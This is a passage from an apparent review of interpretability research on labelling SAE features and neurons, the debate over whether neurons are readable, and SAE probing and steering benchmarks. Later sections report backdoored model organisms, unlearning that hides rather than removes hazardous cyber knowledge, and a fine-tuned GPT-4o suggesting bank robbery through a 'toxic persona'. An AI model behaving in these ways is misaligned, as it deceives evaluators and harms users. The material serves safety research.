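Low figures for the collection of texts do not necessarily mean that a score is unreliable, because a feature for web prose should behave differently on computer code. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections made up mostly of ordinary text. Even drawing a new random sample of passages from the same collection made simulation scores useless for telling features apart. On Pythia, the choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7 per cent.

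Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording of the label changed. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Paulo and colleagues, in which fuzzing agreed well with human ratings. The two teams used different models, SAEs and scorers, so fuzzing may depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

An average over many features can be steady while the individual scores are mostly noise. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the collection of texts, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. In Chanin's repeated SAEBench runs, the automatic interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. With 250 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in two different draws overlapped little more than that, if at all. Anyone who picks a feature for steering because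 its label scored well should first repeat the test on fresh passages.

Even a stable, high score for a label does not show that the model learned the concept, because features of transformers with random weights can also get plausible labels.

### What activates a feature and what it does

Except for the test in which simulated activations replace real ones, the scores above measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could make the model capitalise the next word, or it could help count sentences. In an SAE, the encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the feature's direction determines what it adds to the activation. The weights and the direction can differ considerably.

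Huang and colleagues tested the effects of GPT-2 XL's neurons with prompts such as "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They found no task on which changing a single neuron worked. They then changed groups of neurons with related labels. On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen directly for being active on the relevant tokens had far more effect, so the labels were little help in finding the neurons that affected the answers.

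Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, label features using their effects on the model's output as well as the inputs that activate them. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but when the researchers strengthen it, the model produces words related to war. Neither fact alone gives the right label, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

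They find these effects in two ways. The cheaper one applies the logit lens to the feature's direction $d$ and lists the tokens it promotes or suppresses most:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no text at all. The other strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o-mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

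Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label on inputs and on outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This is lenient because any difference is enough. For outputs, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

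Labels based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on a feature's effects usually did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests, and on Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. Some features that had seemed dead also activated on text suggested by the tokens they promote.

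Paulo and colleagues found further evidence that a label can be poor because it describes the inputs that activate a feature rather than the feature's effect on the output. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening one feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They also measured how much easier it was to guess a feature's label after reading text produced with that feature strengthened. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than features with high ones.

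A list of promoted tokens does not describe every feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined features through the weights they interact with, without running any text through the model. They compared each feature's encoder weights with the input token embeddings and its direction with the unembedding, looking for features tied to a small group of similar tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had such a group on the output side. That share depends on the thresholds they chose, but the pattern across layers held when they changed the thresholds.

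In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features promoted a clear group of output tokens, while more than half did in the last layer. Features that responded to a clear group of input tokens were more common in the early layers and became rare after the first third of the model. The logit lens is therefore a poor way to label this model's early features, which seem to recognise input.

Liu and Deng tested whether the promoted tokens mattered in practice by removing features while the model processed text that strongly activated them. Removing a feature changed the score of the expected token more than removing another feature of similar size from the same position in 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the layer.

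Other features affect where the next layer's attention goes. Some change which earlier positions a token attends to, and others make a token's position attract attention from later ones. Removing a feature of the first kind typically changed the relevant attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For the second kind, the ratio was at least 9. Someone could know which words activate such a feature and which tokens its direction favours, and still miss its main effect. The method covers only the next layer, so it can't show what later layers do with the result.

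### Labels from experiments

When several explanations fit a fixed set of passages, the explainer has to guess which is right. If every passage that activates a feature mentions both snow and mountains, only a new passage that mentions one without the other can show which matters. Bills and colleagues tried a simple version of testing labels on new text. They asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its own label for a neuron, measured the neuron's activations on them and had GPT-4 revise the label. This raised the scores.

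Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that repeats this kind of experiment on neurons in image models. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, with tools to find the images that most activate a neuron and to generate and edit images. After each experiment it can propose another. For example, it could remove the snow from a picture and check whether the neuron's activation falls.

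MAIA's developers tested it on artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Human judges clearly preferred its labels to those of MILAN, an older single-step method, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people with the same tools. The developers also asked MAIA to find neurons in a dog classifier that recognised a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier that used only those neurons did better than one that used all of them. This result is more useful evidence than a label score because it tests the labels on a task.

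Artificial neurons are easier to label than real ones, because each has a correct label that fits in a few words. Atkinson and Feucht also point out that MAIA and the original OpenAI method share a weakness, since both evaluate labels mainly by how well the labels predict activations. An agent working on a language model could also change a feature's strength and read the resulting text, which would test the label against the feature's effects as well as its inputs. Goodfire has since used agents to write descriptions of neurons in language models.

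## Were individual neurons readable all along?

Researchers turned to SAEs after concluding that most neurons were too polysemantic to study one at a time. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was largely mistaken. Cammarata had helped establish it as a co-author of *Zoom In* and OpenAI's 2023 study of neuron labels. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, but the essay started a wide debate. Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic published experiments on the question in November.

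### The cat neuron and the car circuit

The essay begins with the InceptionV1 examples that made polysemanticity famous. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a 19 October MIT Technology Review article on the essay, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape common to both. Olah and colleagues had argued in 2020 against a shared trait such as roundness or shine, but they did not name a V shape. A V shape doesn't obviously explain why the same neuron also responds to cat legs.

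The other example is the circuit in which a car neuron feeds several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind. If that is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real network was a misinterpretation. The lack of a second example is weaker evidence, since it may be partly because so few circuits have been traced by hand.

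Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools and a design that made the later layers overflow. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret when the model used newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated concepts. The small versions instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. This is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, but it comes from an image classifier, which may need far fewer concepts than a language model.

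*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, another old image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's design too, so the result is weak evidence about newer networks.

### One main job per pole

Neurons in many current language models differ from the ReLU neurons of the original transformer. In the SwiGLU design, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input $x$ and multiplies them, after passing one through a function called SiLU:

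$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the first sum works like a gate that is nearly shut when the sum is strongly negative. When the gate is open, the sign of the second sum determines the sign of the activation $a$. Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles and judges them separately.

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. The model, the tools and the criterion have changed, so the two figures don't show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

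Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look cleaner. A neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for an unrelated one counts as two clean poles, but it would be polysemantic if counted as a whole. The result also depends on how the analyst treats weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so it could be counted as having one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

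Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but they are connected through "diy", which contains the first and abbreviates the second.

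A short chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so an explanation invented after training would prove little. Records of the neuron at successive stages of training are better evidence, because they can show whether "diy" came between the other two.

Other 2026 studies also found neurons more useful than researchers had expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Some of the circuits they found had only about 100 neurons.

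*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studied small MLPs trained on clustered data. In the SwiGLU version, about 250 of the 4,096 neurons did nearly all the computation. Of those, 58 per cent had specialised in one cluster, and 72 per cent of the specialised neurons were active mainly on their cluster. Roughly 40 per cent of the 250 were therefore monosemantic, a substantial share but well short of nine in ten, even in a controlled setting.

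### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, is the essay's technical companion. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of an MoE model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If weak activations do so little, a description of a neuron can concentrate on its strong ones. But the neurons set to zero differ from token to token, so the test doesn't show that the model could do without 92 per cent of its neurons.

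To find out what each neuron does in the network, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by function partly answers the objection that any two texts can be made to seem related, but the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

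Research agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Testing a neuron's description against random text can miss that the description is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but is described as responding to "American states". Few random passages mention any state, so the judge would do almost as well with this description as with the right one. Passages about Utah or Ohio would reveal the mistake.

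An accurate judge can also raise many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge has the same 5 per cent error rate on passages where it fires and passages where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. The 95 per cent figure also doesn't show whether SAE features from the same model would do better.

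The simulation test is more demanding because it measures an effect on the model. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from the description, token by token, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the high-activation range, it repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removal did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be repaired, the simulated activations would repair about 5.8.

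Text written with the help of the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that makes this possible captures something that activates the neuron, but it could still miss a second, unrelated input that also does, which is the main worry about polysemantic neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron may respond to varied inputs and still have one consistent effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this idea to re-examine three objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

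Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream into words. Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The logit lens ignores what the later layers would do to an activation, while the J-lens first estimates their average effect. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the J-lens uses

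$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $z_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$ after the last layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions in which $s$ is the same as $t$ or later. The lens then ranks tokens by

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

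If $J_\ell$ were the identity, this would be the logit lens. Later positions also count, so the list contains words that the activation tends to make the model output immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The J-lens shows "spider" partway through the computation, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so it was evidently using the direction that the lens had found.

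The basic version of the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions that distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

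Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why a neuron's outputs can be easier to interpret than its inputs. It is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. The automatic label from Choi and colleagues describes when the neuron is active and doesn't mention John.

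Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This weakens the first objection, but the inputs that activate a neuron still matter even when its output is consistent. A safety team looking for hacking would learn little from a neuron that promotes "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel of John.

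To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. On the third, they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

These findings cover only effects that the J-lens can express as words. Anthropic estimates that the patterns found by the lens account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. The share may differ in Llama, but Liu and Deng showed that some SAE features mainly redirect attention, and a list of words might not reveal a similar effect in a neuron.

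### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their most activating passages, automatic labels and J-lens readings, without needing labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with good labelled data would therefore still want a trained classifier, but neurons offer a starting point when no such data exist. The neurons' output vectors also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

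Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap tried this on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, in which a particular trigger set off the behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. The fine-tuned models reused functions that their neurons had acquired in pretraining, which may explain why labels for the original neurons were still useful.

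The same comparison raised doubts about unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts, as measured by the WMDP-cyber benchmark. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Methods whose effect generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. A low score on the benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the facts are gone.

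### What the critics dispute

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Both commented before Goodfire's November paper, which tested several of the claims.

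The paper does less to answer Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but even with a label for every neuron, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

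The number of neurons involved is itself a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

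| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token, even if every label is right. This is consistent with the circuits of about 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. A circuit only has to explain one behaviour, whereas keeping the overall loss low requires everything that helps the model predict text.

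Goodfire's 92.2 per cent figure also covers only part of each layer. Qwen3.6 has a shared expert that is active on every token, and the researchers left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept came to about 18 per cent, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other MoE models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. They have not yet run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

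### Tests that could separate the two views

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different outcomes when a network has too few neurons. Researchers could test this by training language models of several sizes on the same text and following individual neurons through training. If Cammarata is right, neurons in the smaller models should cover broader versions of the same concepts. Under superposition, more of those neurons should combine unrelated concepts, and the combinations should often differ between training runs.

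A second test would look for later neurons that depend on a combination of earlier ones. If the combination represents a concept that none of the individual labels mentions, as the car circuit once seemed to, even accurate labels for single neurons will miss part of the computation. A broad search that found almost no such cases would be much better evidence for Cammarata's view than the absence of a second published example.

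Labelling tests also need harder comparisons. Researchers could put neurons, SAE features and random directions from the same model through the same procedure, including weak activations and passages that nearly fit each label. They would have to decide in advance what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim.

The choice of text could also change the result. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Ordinary text about Colorado would be a poor test of an explanation of the Colorado neuron, because reading the prompt is already enough to predict the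 behaviour.

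## Do sparse autoencoders do useful work better than simpler tools?

We can't tell whether an SAE is useful in practice just from knowing whether its features are a model's own units. In early 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler tools for detecting a concept or steering a model towards it, and the SAEs mostly did worse. They have done better when researchers did not know in advance which concept to look for.

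### Detecting a concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and kept the activation at the last token. They trained an ordinary probe directly on that activation. For an SAE probe, they passed the activation through a Gemma Scope SAE, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those.

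The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. With enough SAE probes to choose from, some would beat a baseline by luck, so for each task the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data and measured its performance on fresh test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Some of those probes evidently did worse on the test data than their validation scores had suggested.

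Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. SAEs might be expected to help more when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features has fewer ways to fit noise than one that uses thousands of arbitrary numbers.

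They also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to spot the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The feature was not active on the French phrase, and its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

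In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in detecting harmful intent. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would generalise better to unfamiliar data. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), it said the prediction had proved mostly false and that results on tasks such as unlearning were also poor.

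Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was weak. The Anthropic probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each number in the raw residual stream activations. A feature's highest strength can show that a concept appeared somewhere in the text, but the individual numbers in the residual stream have no clear meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes each feature's highest strength across the whole text, the probes won on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. That share fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers added a baseline that could learn which tokens to focus on.

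SAEs did better in one experiment on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature's predictions often differed from the labels, and the labels were often wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models that contradicted 25 per cent of them. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels, probably because a classifier with one feature can't easily fit the errors. But most of the sentences labelled grammatical that the logistic regression classified as ungrammatical were also mislabelled, so someone checking the dataset could have found the problem without an SAE.

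A faulty benchmark probably doesn't explain these results. Chanin found that the version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks was the most reliable of the SAEBench measures in the 2026 audit.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept. Each method that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included harder cases, in which a word related to the concept appeared with a different meaning.

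In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma 2 work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question therefore scores zero.

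One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

$$w = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

The resulting direction can be used for both detection and steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, instead learns one direction by training on both tasks together. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

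| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from using the wrong feature. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the training examples instead of relying on the automatic labels, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90 per cent of the gap to the best method. They accept that poor labels partly caused the weakness, since automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so even a well-chosen feature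 did little better than a method with no access to the model's internals.

Better selection did not improve steering. Detecting a concept and producing it are evidently different problems, because linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. A probe's weights partly cancel out whatever else is in the activation, so adding them to the residual stream does not necessarily produce the concept.

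### Why a labelled probe has the advantage

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a basic reason to expect these results. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks. If $x$ is the activation, $f(x)$ the list of feature strengths and $y$ the correct answer, then

$$I(y; f(x)) \le I(y; x)$$

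where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since reconstructions are imperfect, the features usually lose something.

The inequality limits the best possible classifier, but it doesn't determine how well a simple classifier can learn from 50 examples. Discarding irrelevant information might help such a classifier, even if some useful information is lost too, but the tests with scarce and noisy data showed no such benefit.

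The training objectives also favour the probe. Researchers fit a probe to the concept they want but train an SAE without reference to that concept. The closest SAE feature may be too narrow, like the one for English mentions of living rooms, or have gaps because of absorption. If the concept is rare, the dictionary may have no feature for it. For steering, SAEs also compete with prompting, which has an advantage because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions.

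### A better way to choose features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They chose features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

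On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only common topics that matched a feature well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the new topics were easier.

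The results are stronger on the scores for including the concept. SAE steering had scored far below prompting on features with ordinary automatic labels, but most of that gap closed on the selected features. Gemma Scope evidently contains many features that steer towards a clear topic, and labelled data can help researchers find them. That makes SAEs look better than they did in AxBench, but labels are still needed. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

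### When the concept is the answer

In all of these tests, the researcher supplies the concept. Peng and colleagues, three of whom later proposed the theory of atomic features, argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher wants to find out which concept matters. The concept can be a familiar one. For example, an analyst knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines attract more clicks.

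Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues that generates hypotheses from text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. First, an SAE converts an embedding of each text into feature strengths. A statistical model then selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate each selected feature with texts that don't, and describes the difference. The result is a readable hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

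Movva and colleagues compared the SAE method with simpler ones: selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for hypotheses, using topic models and counting short phrases. The SAE method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the others did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

An unreliable feature does less harm here than in detection. Once researchers have used the SAE to form the hypothesis that mentioning protests is linked to clicks, they can have a language model check every headline for protests and test the link without using the feature again. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines doesn't distort that test, although it could cause researchers to overlook a good hypothesis.

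The link may also have another cause. For example, a popular website might publish more headlines about protests. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* takes such factors into account when selecting features, but the researcher has to specify them.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to find signs of AI-written text and reports that these signs make strong classifiers. An earlier experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues shows why people need to be able to inspect them. One SAE feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A simpler method could also have revealed this. When the researchers ran their ordinary probe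 over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

SAEs and related methods can also help researchers discover how a model reaches an answer. Peng and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on a model that was writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the second would end in "rabbit". As soon as the model had finished the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Experiments that changed the model's activations confirmed this. Researchers would not have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" in advance. But SAEs are no longer the only option for such searches, since Anthropic's J-lens found the unstated word "spider" inside Claude without using an SAE.

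The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results. They also acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

### The persona feature

One of the best-known examples of discovery with an SAE comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team got the same effect by training on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

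Neither car repair nor insecure code suggests an obvious concept to probe for. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer and ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average strength increased:

$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

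They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. Ten stood out for causing misaligned answers while at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Most of the other nine features were related to sarcasm or fiction. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

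The persona feature could also serve as an early warning. The feature's activity rose substantially when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

Soligo and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler method. They took a different model's average activation on misaligned answers and subtracted its average on aligned ones. The resulting direction could also make an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better. Finding a direction that controls emergent misalignment therefore did not require an SAE. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler approaches, but this is their judgment of their own project rather than the result of a controlled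 comparison.

Their SAE did provide detail that a single direction would not. In models trained on obviously bad advice, the sarcasm features were more active, and these models gave more satirical answers. Subtly bad advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Soligo and colleagues also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to apply their method to each kind separately.

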